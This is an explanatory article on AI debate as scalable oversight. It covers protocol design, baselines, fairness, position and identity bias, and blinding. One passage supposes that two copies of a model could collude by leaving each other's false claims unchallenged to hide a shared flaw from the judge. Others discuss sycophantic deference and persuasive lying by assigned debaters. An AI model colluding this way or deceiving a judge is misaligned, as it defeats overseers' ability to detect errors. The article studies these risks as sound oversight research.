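# AI debate protocols with blinded debaters and a separate judge: design, fairness and reliability

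## The parts of a debate protocol and what "fair" can mean

An AI debate is a procedure in which two large language models (LLMs) argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which made the better case. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Others have since used it to rank chatbots and to improve the answers that groups of models give, so the word "debate" now covers experiments that have little in common.

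A debate starts from a question, usually one with two candidate answers. Each debater is a model instructed to persuade the judge of one answer, called its side. The debaters write arguments over a fixed number of rounds and can read each other's arguments from earlier rounds. The judge reads the transcript of these arguments and gives a verdict for one side. A separate judge is one that is neither of the debaters.

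The protocol sets the many detailed rules of a debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time. They capped each speech at 150 words, because model judges tend to favour the longer argument, and gave each debater a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could read.

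### The debate game of 2018

Rewarding a model for answers people like works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game to address this weakness. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim, which the researchers call empirical, that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that two well-trained agents will settle into telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

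"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every fact about both places, because the debate follows one line of argument and each side has a motive to steer it to the other's weakest point.

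In theory, debate lets a judge who can make only quick checks settle very hard problems. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous limit. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a proof that, with perfect play, such a judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They also warn that the result is an analogy for real debates, since nobody expects real models to play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

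Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was a small image classifier trained to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest debater declared the true digit and the liar declared another. They took turns revealing one real pixel at a time, and the judge then chose which of the two digits fitted better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The scoring gave the liar the best of its nine possible lies, so the improvement does not come simply from cutting ten choices down to two.

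Much of the honest debater's advantage came from the rule that the liar had to declare a digit in advance. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Moving second also helped slightly, as discussed in "Assigning sides and ordering the speeches". Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. This restriction hurt the honest debater, who could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

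This result shows that a debater with the truth on its side can pick better evidence than a debater without it, at least in small pictures. It may not carry over to arguments in words, because no pixel could be false, whereas a language model can make things up. The debaters were also search programs that could try thousands of moves against the judge before choosing one. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's short public account of the work, calls the experiments "quite preliminary" and acknowledges that people may turn out to be poor judges of even the simplest disputed fact.

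In the original debate game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. In most later experiments, the experimenters assign the sides, which guarantees that one debater defends a false answer and lets them count how often the judge accepts it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried an intermediate version called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other.

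### Three uses of the same word

The 2018 proposal is a form of scalable oversight, in which a weaker supervisor checks a stronger system. The debate is meant to help a judge who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates with a known answer in which the judge picks the correct side. Khan and colleagues created a gap in knowledge by letting only the debaters read a science-fiction story. Kenton and colleagues added questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge has the same information as the debaters but is a weaker model.

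*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) uses debates for a different purpose, to rank models. Nine models argued in pairs over 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and GPT-4 judged. Each pair debated every topic twice with the roles reversed, and a model won a topic only if it won both debates. The resulting ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Because the topics have no answer key, the design can't test whether the winning side was right. The agreement with Chatbot Arena means that the judge's preferences resemble the users'.

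The remaining use has neither assigned sides nor a separate judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of test questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best debate variant 73.8%, and a majority vote before any discussion 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

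They explain the result with a model of how an agent changes its mind. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight for each vote it sees for that answer. Suppose an agent and its four peers each start with weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, a belief of 60%. The agent reads five answers, including its own, and on average three of them are right. The weights become 9 and 6, which is 60% again. In any single run the belief drifts up or down, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. A majority vote, by contrast, amplifies a small lead. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time.

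The proof depends on agents updating according to how many agents give each answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a proof by Hu and colleagues, in which agents instead infer a shared underlying concept from each other's answers and can, under further conditions, become more accurate than their initial majority.

Neither proof settles anything about a debate with a judge. When the protocol assigns the sides, every transcript has exactly one debater for each answer, so the judge can learn only from the arguments and not from how many debaters support each answer. It would therefore be a mistake to read *Debate or Vote* as evidence that debate fails as oversight, or to recommend a revise-and-vote system because judged debates work. Results on the number of rounds also differ. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that extra rounds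 of discussion before a vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues cut their judged debates from three rounds to one, they saw no significant effect.

### What a debate has to beat

If a judge picks the correct side 80% of the time after a debate, the debate may have raised the judge's accuracy, lowered it, or made no difference. Experimenters run comparison conditions to find out which.

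Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can question the expert, but there is no opponent. The consultant is randomly assigned to defend either the correct answer or the wrong one, and may write twice as much per round as a debater to keep the amount of argument equal. The design imitates a bad case of training by human approval, in which the raters cannot tell true from false and so reward whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. Consultancy is still used with human judges, for instance in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which compared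 it with debate on claims about COVID-19.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always trusts it scores only 50%. The same judge does much better if the consultant chooses its own side. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that came without a source article, so a judge who always trusted it would have scored 84% on them. A consultancy accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know who chose the side.

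The more demanding comparison is the direct-answer condition, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers and decides alone. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge and pair it with an expert judge who reads the full story, which gives debate a floor and a ceiling. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the Kenton experiments, debate always led to more accuracy than consultancy, but the results against the judge answering alone were mixed wherever the debaters had no text that the judge lacked (see "Whether the judge picks the correct side"). Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate always led to more accuracy in these experiments, which is true only of the comparison with consultancy.

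It also helps to know what the judge believed before the debate. Michael and colleagues had their human judges state a probability for each answer before reading any argument, and in 91% of debates it lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges rarely favored either answer much at the start. A model judge may well be able to answer a general-knowledge question without the debate, in which case a correct verdict is not evidence that the debate helped. Judges may also differ in how they use what they read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference between human and model judges.

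### Three senses of fairness

"Fair" can refer to any of three properties of a debate protocol, and a protocol can have one without the others.

*Equal treatment* means swapping the two models' names, sides or positions leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged. The two need not win equally often, since one may argue better. *Merit* means the better argument wins. *Truth advantage* means the debater with the correct side wins more often than its opponent.

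A judge can treat two debaters exactly equally and still be unfit to supervise anything. Suppose two models debate whether 91 is a prime number. One says it is not, because 7 times 13 is 91. The other says it is, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. If the judge ignores both arguments and flips a coin, each model wins half the time, whatever its name, whichever side it argues and whoever speaks first. But the worse argument and the false answer also win half the time.

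Serious work also confuses the different senses of "fair". Moniri and colleagues write that, because of its symmetry, their evaluation is "fair regardless of the strength or weakness of the judge model". This is mostly right if "fair" means equal treatment, since each model takes each role once, although a judge biased toward one model's style would still treat them unequally. But they also concede that a weak judge will reward the model that is better at seeming coherent over the one that is coherent. With such a judge, the evaluation is not fair in the sense of rewarding merit or finding the truth.

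Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formally distinguish debates that treat both debaters equally from debates that reward the truth. If the speaking order is random and both debaters follow the same rules, swapping their answers exactly reverses the value of the game, so neither has a built-in advantage. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always ends in an answer with no error. In their simplified model, debaters can only reveal true facts, one at a time, to a judge who allows a limited number of turns. The debate is truth-promoting if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact on which the answer depends. With fewer turns, this is no longer guaranteed, even though the rules still treat both debaters equally.

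The better-argued case can also be the false one. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, 46% of the judges' errors followed a failure by the honest debater, who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge who goes by the arguments may then rightly find the liar's case better and still be wrong about the question. Merit is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide which argument was better. *This House Debates AI* used five raters for each of 100 anonymised debates between a language model and experienced human debaters. The raters named a winner and scored eleven qualities. The model scored higher than the humans on most points of presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about level on most points of substance, so a judge easily impressed by polish could have favoured the model for its presentation.

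Truth advantage is easier to measure, provided the question has a correct answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute complained to Quanta Magazine that the tests so far had clear right and wrong answers, which many real questions lack. Khan and colleagues give each model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for debates in which it defends the correct answer and one for debates in which it defends the wrong one. The truth advantage is the first rating minus the second. On this scale, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Kenton and colleagues used the same measure and found a positive advantage for every debater they tested.

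For oversight, that gap should be large, which makes equal treatment harder to define. Suppose the correct side wins 80% of the time, whichever model defends it. Model A then wins 80% of its debates when it defends the correct answer and 20% when the sides are swapped, so the protocol fails the test. On a single question, only a judge unaffected by the truth could pass. The sensible repair is to apply that part of the test to the pair of debates together. Khan and colleagues do this when they compare debaters. They run each match with both assignments of answers and average the two win rates, since some answers are easier to defend than others. For oversight, then, equal treatment should mean that names and positions make no difference and that each model defends each side equally often.

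### A running example

In an example protocol, models from families A and B debate a question with two candidate answers, one of them correct, and a model from family C judges. A family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A random draw decides which debater defends the correct answer. The debaters argue for three rounds, giving six speeches in total, and the judge reads the transcript and names the answer it finds better supported. The judge comes from a third family so that it never grades its own family's writing, which guards against family preference (see "Choosing a judge from a third model family").

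Neither debater learns who the other is. Each debater's instructions contain the question, its side, the rules and the speeches so far, and refer to the opponent only as the other debater. Michael and colleagues similarly hid the identities of human participants from one another until the debate was over and they had filled in a feedback form. In the example, only the debaters are blinded. Whether the judge knows which model wrote which speech is a separate setting, and changing it can change the verdict even if the speeches stay the same.

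## Assigning sides and ordering the speeches

Drawing sides at random, as in the running example, prevents anyone from deliberately giving one model the easier side, but one model still gets it on any single question. A side swap runs the same question again with the sides exchanged, so that each model argues both. An order swap exchanges which debater speaks first or appears first in the transcript, so that each model takes both positions. The other rules, such as the number of rounds and the word limit, are the same for both debaters but can still favour one side of the question.

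### Who defends which answer

If two models argue both sides of many cases equally often, the strength of the cases cancels out, so a model that still wins more than half of them must itself be influencing the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used this to measure how much a verdict depends on the advocate. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed, and had four models write arguments for both parties. Each of 20 judges (a model with a particular reasoning setting) then received the facts and one argument per party, always from two different models. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the judge. If sides had not been assigned at random, differences between the cases could have produced a gap that large.

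A debater may also have to argue against its own view of the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied this in *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They used subjective questions, which have no answer key, and compared each model's success with what it had believed before the debate. Models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they already believed.

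Swapping sides evens out the handicap of arguing against one's own belief between the two models, but does not remove it. If A and B both believe that 91 is not prime, whichever model defends "prime" has to argue against its own belief. The correct side may therefore have an advantage because true answers are easier to defend, or because models argue better for what they believe. Both explanations favor the correct side when the models would get the question right by themselves, so they can't be told apart on those questions. Belief favors the false answer on questions the models would get wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor most needs the debate. Experimenters can check for this by asking each model for its own answer before sides are drawn, then looking separately at the debates in which the models were wrong.

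Some experiments avoid comparing models by using the same one for both debaters, as Carro and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5 in their 2026 experiments. Neither side then has the more skilful advocate, so the experiments test only whether the correct side wins.

### Speaking at once or in turn

In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's speech before writing its own for the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the speeches from earlier rounds.

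The second speaker in a sequential debate may have an advantage, either because it knows what it has to answer or because the judge reads its speech last. Moving second helped slightly in the digit game of 2018. The 2025 study by Carro's group found that sequential debates biased the judge towards the second speaker, so the group used simultaneous speeches in 2026.

Simultaneous speeches remove the second speaker's extra knowledge, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other. The effect of this reading order is easy to test. Neither speech in a round replies to the other, so an experimenter can swap them without changing a word. Carro and colleagues did this for 100 pairs of statements, producing 200 transcripts. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put replies before the speeches they reply to, so the experimenter has to run a new debate. Any difference in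 the verdict may then come from the new arguments as well as the new order.

A drawback of the simultaneous format is that the first round contains no replies, and both debaters can save a claim for the last round, when nobody can answer it. In a sequential debate, only the last speaker can do that.

### Rounds, word limits and quotations

When debaters speak simultaneously, they need at least two rounds to respond to each other, because neither has seen the other's speech in the first. Surprisingly, Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect when they cut three rounds to one. Their judges may have taken little from the replies, or the effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

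A protocol can also give each round a purpose. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models argue in six alternating turns over who committed the crime in a detective story. Each debater first described the case using facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. Rebuttals could offer new interpretations but no new evidence, so the last speaker could not introduce a fact that the other side had no chance to contest.

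Word limits keep a debater from winning by length alone. Carro and colleagues limited speeches to 100 words to hold human judges' attention. The concern about length is reasonable but hard to confirm in people. When Liu and colleagues lengthened one side's case, verdicts moved towards that side by an estimated 11 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 22.

Giving both debaters the same word limit can favor false claims, because correcting an error often takes more words than stating it. If one debater makes five doubtful claims in 100 words, its opponent has an average of only 20 words to answer each. A tight word limit therefore has much the same effect as too few turns in Kovařík and Carey's model.

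When debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, quotations give the judge evidence that can be checked. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program searched the story for each quoted passage and showed the judge whether it had been found. This resembles the rule in the digit game that no pixel could be false. A genuine quotation can still mislead, for instance by stopping just before the sentence that changes its meaning, and the judge then depends on the opponent to supply the rest. Kenton and colleagues note that verified quotations also limit what an experiment can show about oversight, because the debaters' main advantage becomes access to a text. A future system might instead reason better than its judge about material that both can read. When a question has no source text, quotations cannot be checked this way, and the judge depends on the opponent to challenge a study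 that a debater has invented.

### When a debater refuses or gives up its side

Developers train their models to be truthful, so a model that has to defend a false answer may refuse or drift towards the true one. Carro and colleagues expected some debaters to exploit loose wording until both were saying much the same thing, so they required each debater to keep to a broader position that matched its side. In one debate, the false statement was that the United States had funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then judged it unworkable. Its defender had to argue that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde. The rule keeps the two positions distinct, but it may also make the false side easier to refute than it would be if its debater could lie more carefully.

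The way an experimenter counts refusals affects the result. Suppose model A refuses in 20 of its 100 debates on the false side and wins 50 of the other 80. If refusals count as losses, A wins 50% on that side. If the experimenter drops those debates, A wins 62.5%. Counting refusals as losses also credits the judge with 20 correct verdicts in debates where it had no opposing arguments to compare. The experimenter could instead rerun each debate until the debater complies, but then the published transcripts don't show how often it refused. Liu and colleagues regenerated debates whenever either side fell short of a quality standard, which is sensible for an experiment on human judges but would be a mistake in a comparison of debaters. It is safest to report refusals for each model and side, and to give win rates both with and without them.

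A model that admits it is defending a falsehood tells the judge what the judge needs to know, so it is odd, for oversight, to treat the concession as a failure. The original game allowed this honest outcome, but assigning sides rules it out.

### Measured effects of speaking order

The clearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, because their judges read identical speeches in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of three judges, all small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each judge's instructions included a correct general belief about the topic.

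| Judge | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that the debates either helped all three judges or harmed all three. Even with the correct side first, the debates did not improve accuracy in every condition. Qwen judges with a false initial belief lost accuracy in both orders. So did Gemma when it had no belief in its instructions, although it was still far more accurate with the correct side first (67.7% against 27.3%). Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable judge, showed no significant order effect. With a correct belief, it scored 90.9% with the correct side first and 96.0% with it second.

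Human judges may be sensitive to order too. Liu and colleagues, whose main experiment planted rhetorical tricks in the speeches, had 369 participants each read one debate and name the culprit. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. About six in ten therefore sided with the first speaker, whether or not that speaker was right.

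That evidence is weaker than it looks because the study used only four stories, each in a single order. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the evidence against the culprit happened to be plainer in the two stories where the accuser spoke first, the same gap could appear without any order effect. The difference is highly significant when participants are compared, but having many participants doesn't make up for having few stories. A proper order swap would have presented each story in both orders.

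Suttle and Lillis did run such a swap. They repeated every trial that had paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as advocates, this time with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least steady, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. In their table of results, seven of the 20 set-ups lean significantly towards one position, two towards the first party and five towards the second. (Their text lists an eighth, Gemini 3 Pro, but the newer version that replaced it in the table shows no lean.)

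The direction of the bias varies. Carro's group found a second-speaker advantage in its sequential debates and a first-speaker advantage among the small judges of simultaneous ones, and the legal judges showed bias in both directions. No standard correction can work for every judge, so experimenters have to measure the effect for the judge they use.

### Why a reversal rate above 50% cannot be plain noise

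The highest reversal rates come from *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), in which models from four open-weight families compared two answers to the same prompt, seeing each pair in both orders. The models judged single answers rather than debates, but choosing between two texts is a similar task. The winner changed in 55.4% of 4,656 paired verdicts. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

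It is tempting to read such figures as simple unreliability. But suppose that a judge ignores position and is merely unsure of itself. On a given pair, it picks A's answer with probability *p* each time, independently, whichever answer comes first. The verdicts differ if it picks A and then B, or B and then A, so the chance of a reversal is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.9 this is 18%. The maximum is 50%, at *p* = 0.5, where the judge chooses at random. A mixture of easy and hard pairs cannot exceed 50% either, because its rate is an average of rates that are each at most 50%. A true rate above 50% therefore means that the second verdict tends to contradict the first, which independent and symmetric noise cannot produce. Since the experimenter changed only the order, the judge must be responding to the order.

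If a judge ignores the content and picks the answer shown first with probability *q*, swapping the order changes the winner whenever the judge picks the same position both times. This happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², or about 79% for *q* = 0.88, which matches Gemma's rate. Across the four judges, 77.8% of individual verdicts went to the answer shown first.

A judge that reverses fewer than 50% of its verdicts may still be biased. One that decides by position on 40% of pairs and by content on the rest reverses 40% of its verdicts, so the reversal rates of Llama and Qwen alone can't show whether they are biased. A rate above 50% can also arise by chance in a small sample. The fractions published by Suttle and Lillis imply about 116 pairs per judge, and with that many pairs, a judge choosing at random would match or exceed GPT-5-nano's 58% about 6% of the time. GPT-5-nano also chose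 the first party in 51% of verdicts, so it may have been choosing at random, or it may have favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that, for almost all their judges, reversing the order changes far more verdicts than ordinary instability does. They measured instability by asking each judge to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Among the steadier judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time. By the same formula, two independent runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases, yet reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so order very probably matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with the larger budget, gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, which instability alone could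 explain. The comparison is rough because judges may be more or less stable when they read arguments. Running the same transcript twice in the same order would give a better baseline.

### What averaging the two orders discards

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each debate in both speaking orders and average the results. A debater scores one point for winning both, half a point for winning one and nothing for losing both. If a judge always picks the first speaker, each debater wins once and they tie.

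Averaging also discards any preference the judge had between the arguments in the reversed pairs. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs reverse and A wins 30 of the other 40. A's average score is 60%, from 30 wins and 60 half-points, but A won 75% of the pairs that did not reverse. The 60% may understate the judge's preference for A, because a mild preference is hidden whenever the effect of position is stronger, while the 75% may overstate it, because verdicts that survive a swap are likely to come from more lopsided pairs. Awuni and colleagues faced this problem when measuring family preference, which was 6.7 points on average but 21.1 points among the pairs that did not reverse. They do not treat the larger figure as a correction, because dropping the reversed pairs also changes how much each judge contributes.

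In the debates of Carro and colleagues, Gemma scored 94.8% when the correct side spoke first and 29.3% when it spoke second. These scores average to 62%, well below the 77% Gemma had before the debate, but the average doesn't show that the loss came entirely from the debates with the correct side second. Researchers who average over both orders should therefore also publish the reversal rate, how often the first speaker won both times, and how often the second speaker did.

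### Four debates per question

Two sides and two orders make four debates per question. Suppose that models A and B argue all four versions of many questions and that A wins at these invented rates:

| | A speaks first | A speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the correct answer | 83% | 59% |
| A defends the wrong answer | 63% | 39% |

A's mean win rate is 61%. It averages 71% with the correct answer and 51% with the wrong one, so the side shifts its win rate by 10 points either way. It averages 73% when it speaks first and 49% when it speaks second, so the order shifts it by 12 points. The four numbers follow from these effects. For example, the top left cell is 50 + 11 + 10 + 12 = 83, where 11 is the lead over 50% that A keeps after both swaps.

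The same table gives the judge's accuracy, which is how often the correct side wins. When A defends the wrong answer, the correct side wins the debates A loses, which are 37% and 61% in the two cells. Averaged over all four cells, the correct side wins 60% of the debates. Swapping sides should cancel the advantage of defending the correct answer when experimenters compare A and B. That advantage is the main result for oversight, though, so they should report it separately before averaging over sides.

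Two debates would have been enough to find the mean. If A defends the correct answer and speaks first, then defends the wrong answer and speaks second, its rates are 83% and 39%, which also average 61%. But the 44-point difference combines the effects of side and order, and these two debates can't separate them. The other two cells also average 61% but differ by only 4 points, because the two effects nearly cancel. This assumes that the effects add. If speaking first helped more on the wrong side than on the correct one, two debates could also give a misleading mean.

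Even four debates cannot show what causes the remaining 11 points. A may have argued better than B, the judge may prefer A's writing style, or A may have argued much better while the judge slightly disliked its style. All three explanations predict the same four win rates, because A has the same skill and style on every side and in every position.

### Symmetry and weak judges

The example supports part of Moniri and colleagues' claim that their symmetrical design is fair with any judge, strong or weak. If the order effect were 25 points instead of 12, A's win rates would be 96%, 46%, 76% and 26%, but the mean would still be 61%. So a judge with a strong position bias need not favour either model.

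The claim fails for the remaining 11 points. If A and B argue equally well but the judge likes A's style, A wins 61% of the debates even in a perfectly symmetrical design. The swaps only equalize side and position, so they don't remove a judge's preference for one model. Awuni and colleagues measured such a bias after averaging both orders. The judge's family preference remained because it stays with the model wherever its answer appears (see "Choosing a judge from a third model family").

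A weak judge can also hide a real difference between debaters. If it always picks the first speaker, A's win rates are 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%, which average 50% no matter how much better A argues. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the least steady of the legal judges, may be a milder case. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in only 63% of its verdicts, compared with 90% when DeepSeek's chat model judged the same prompts. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. When it was given only an argument against its first decision, it switched 82% of the time, so it was certainly not just sticking to that decision.

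A narrow gap between advocates doesn't always mean a weak judge. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the strongest advocate also won only about two-thirds of its cases against the weakest. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to that model, seldom changed its verdict when the order of speeches changed, and did so in only about a tenth of cases when given one-sided arguments. Its verdicts seem to have depended mostly on its own reading of the law. Moniri and colleagues' symmetrical design would produce a close contest with either a weak judge or a judge like this, and the reversal rate is one way to distinguish the two.

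Experimenters have to change the speeches to separate argument from style. Suttle and Lillis set a model against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though the margins were small and only one was significant on its own. The result suggests that these judges responded to legal content, but it does not show how much of one model's lead over a different model comes from content.

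## Hiding the debaters' identities from each other

Exchanging sides and speaking order gives two models the same conditions, but a model may still argue differently if it knows which model it is facing. For example, it might concede points it would otherwise contest if its opponent is a more famous model. Hiding the debaters' identities from each other should prevent this. Most of the evidence on identity bias comes from experiments in which models revise their answers and then vote, and only some of it applies to a debate with assigned sides and a separate judge.

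### What a blinded debater knows

In the running example, a blinded debater receives its assigned side and the speeches so far, but not the opposing model's name, developer, size or past results. It also isn't told whether the opponent is a copy of itself.

Blinding removes the debaters' names but still shows each debater which speeches are its own, because the debater needs this to identify the case it must defend. In the main experiment on identity bias, the prompts never contained model names, and the researchers instead removed the distinction between an agent's own answer and another agent's.

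A blinded debater can still learn about its opponent from the speeches. It may recognise the style (see "Whether removing names hides which model is speaking"), and it can adjust to its opponent's behaviour. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray the other. When an opponent changed its strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds. A debater might similarly notice that its opponent never defends its sources and press the point. The protocol need not prevent this, because the debater is responding to what its opponent has done in the debate.

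### Four behaviours that a name could set off

One worry is that debaters will defer to each other, because language models are prone to sycophancy, or adopting someone else's view whatever its merits. A debater with an assigned side can't switch sides, so its deference would show up as needless concessions or weak rebuttals. The opposite fault is clinging to its own answer, dismissing a good objection because it came from someone else and repeating a claim that the objection has already refuted.

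A debater could also use what it learned in training about a particular opponent. If it had read that model B often invents references, it might challenge references from B that it would accept from another model. It would then treat the two opponents differently for reasons unrelated to their speeches.

The last worry is that two copies of one model might cooperate by leaving each other's false claims unchallenged. Neither gains by this within a single debate, because one debater's win is the other's loss. It becomes a danger if the model has some aim beyond the verdict, such as keeping a shared flaw hidden from the judge. Of the four worries, this would be the most damaging to oversight, because the judge depends on each debater to expose the other's errors.

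### Conformity and obstinacy

In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2026), Choi, Zhu and Li, who earlier wrote *Debate or Vote*, measured how often agents defer to a peer or cling to their own answers. Five copies of one model answered a question, then each read one other copy's answer and answered again. Among the cases where the two initial answers differed, *conformity* is the share in which the agent adopted its peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it repeated its own. In the remaining cases, the agent chose a third answer.

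An agent may switch answers because it finds the other answer more plausible, so high conformity doesn't prove bias. To separate bias from plausibility, Choi and colleagues extend the belief model from *Debate or Vote*, in which an agent adds to its score for an answer each time it sees that answer. In their version, the amount added depends on who gave the answer.

Suppose an agent answered X and its peer answered Y. The agent's scores are 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for a third answer, Z. It adds a weight of 1 to the score for its own answer and 3 to the score for its peer's, so the scores become 4, 5 and 1. The agent then draws its next answer at random in proportion to these scores, which gives it a 0.5 probability of switching to Y (its conformity) and a 0.4 probability of keeping X (its obstinacy). Y is now more likely than X, although the agent favoured X before reading its peer's answer.

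If it had given both answers a weight of 2, the scores would have become 5, 4 and 1. Conformity would be 0.4 and obstinacy 0.5, so the agent would more often stay with the answer it believed in. The general rule, with *b* for the scores before the update, *w* for the weights and *T* for the total afterwards, is

conformity − obstinacy = (*b*_peer − *b*_own)/*T* + (*w*_peer − *w*_own)/*T*.

The first term is the belief difference, here (2 − 3)/10 = −0.1. The second is the identity bias, here (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. Their sum is 0.1, the gap between 0.5 and 0.4.

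An experimenter can see the answers but not the two terms, so Choi and colleagues run the discussion with and without labels that show an agent which answer is its own. Without labels, an agent has no basis for weighting the answers unequally, so the second term should be zero. The *Identity Bias Coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. In the example it is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. A positive coefficient means that the agent gives extra weight to its peer's answer when it sees the labels, and a negative one means that it gives extra weight to its own.

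The subtraction gives exactly 0.2 because both pairs of weights add up to 4. If the agent without labels had given each answer a weight of 1, the gap would have been −0.125 and the coefficient 0.225. This error averages out when the agents are copies of one model. If the model tends to favour X, the agent that answered X is equally likely to be the reader or the one whose answer is read, so the belief differences cancel over many questions. In theory, the gap without labels should therefore average zero.

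### Taking the labels out of the prompt

The standard prompt shows the agent its own previous answer as its "most recent opinion", then the peer's answer under the heading of other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt lists both as numbered opinions from agents, in random order. Anonymisation requires only this change to the prompt, without retraining or a different model.

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), the professional medicine part of MMLU (a collection of exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives conformity minus obstinacy after one round of discussion, first with labels and then without.

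| Model | GPQA | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
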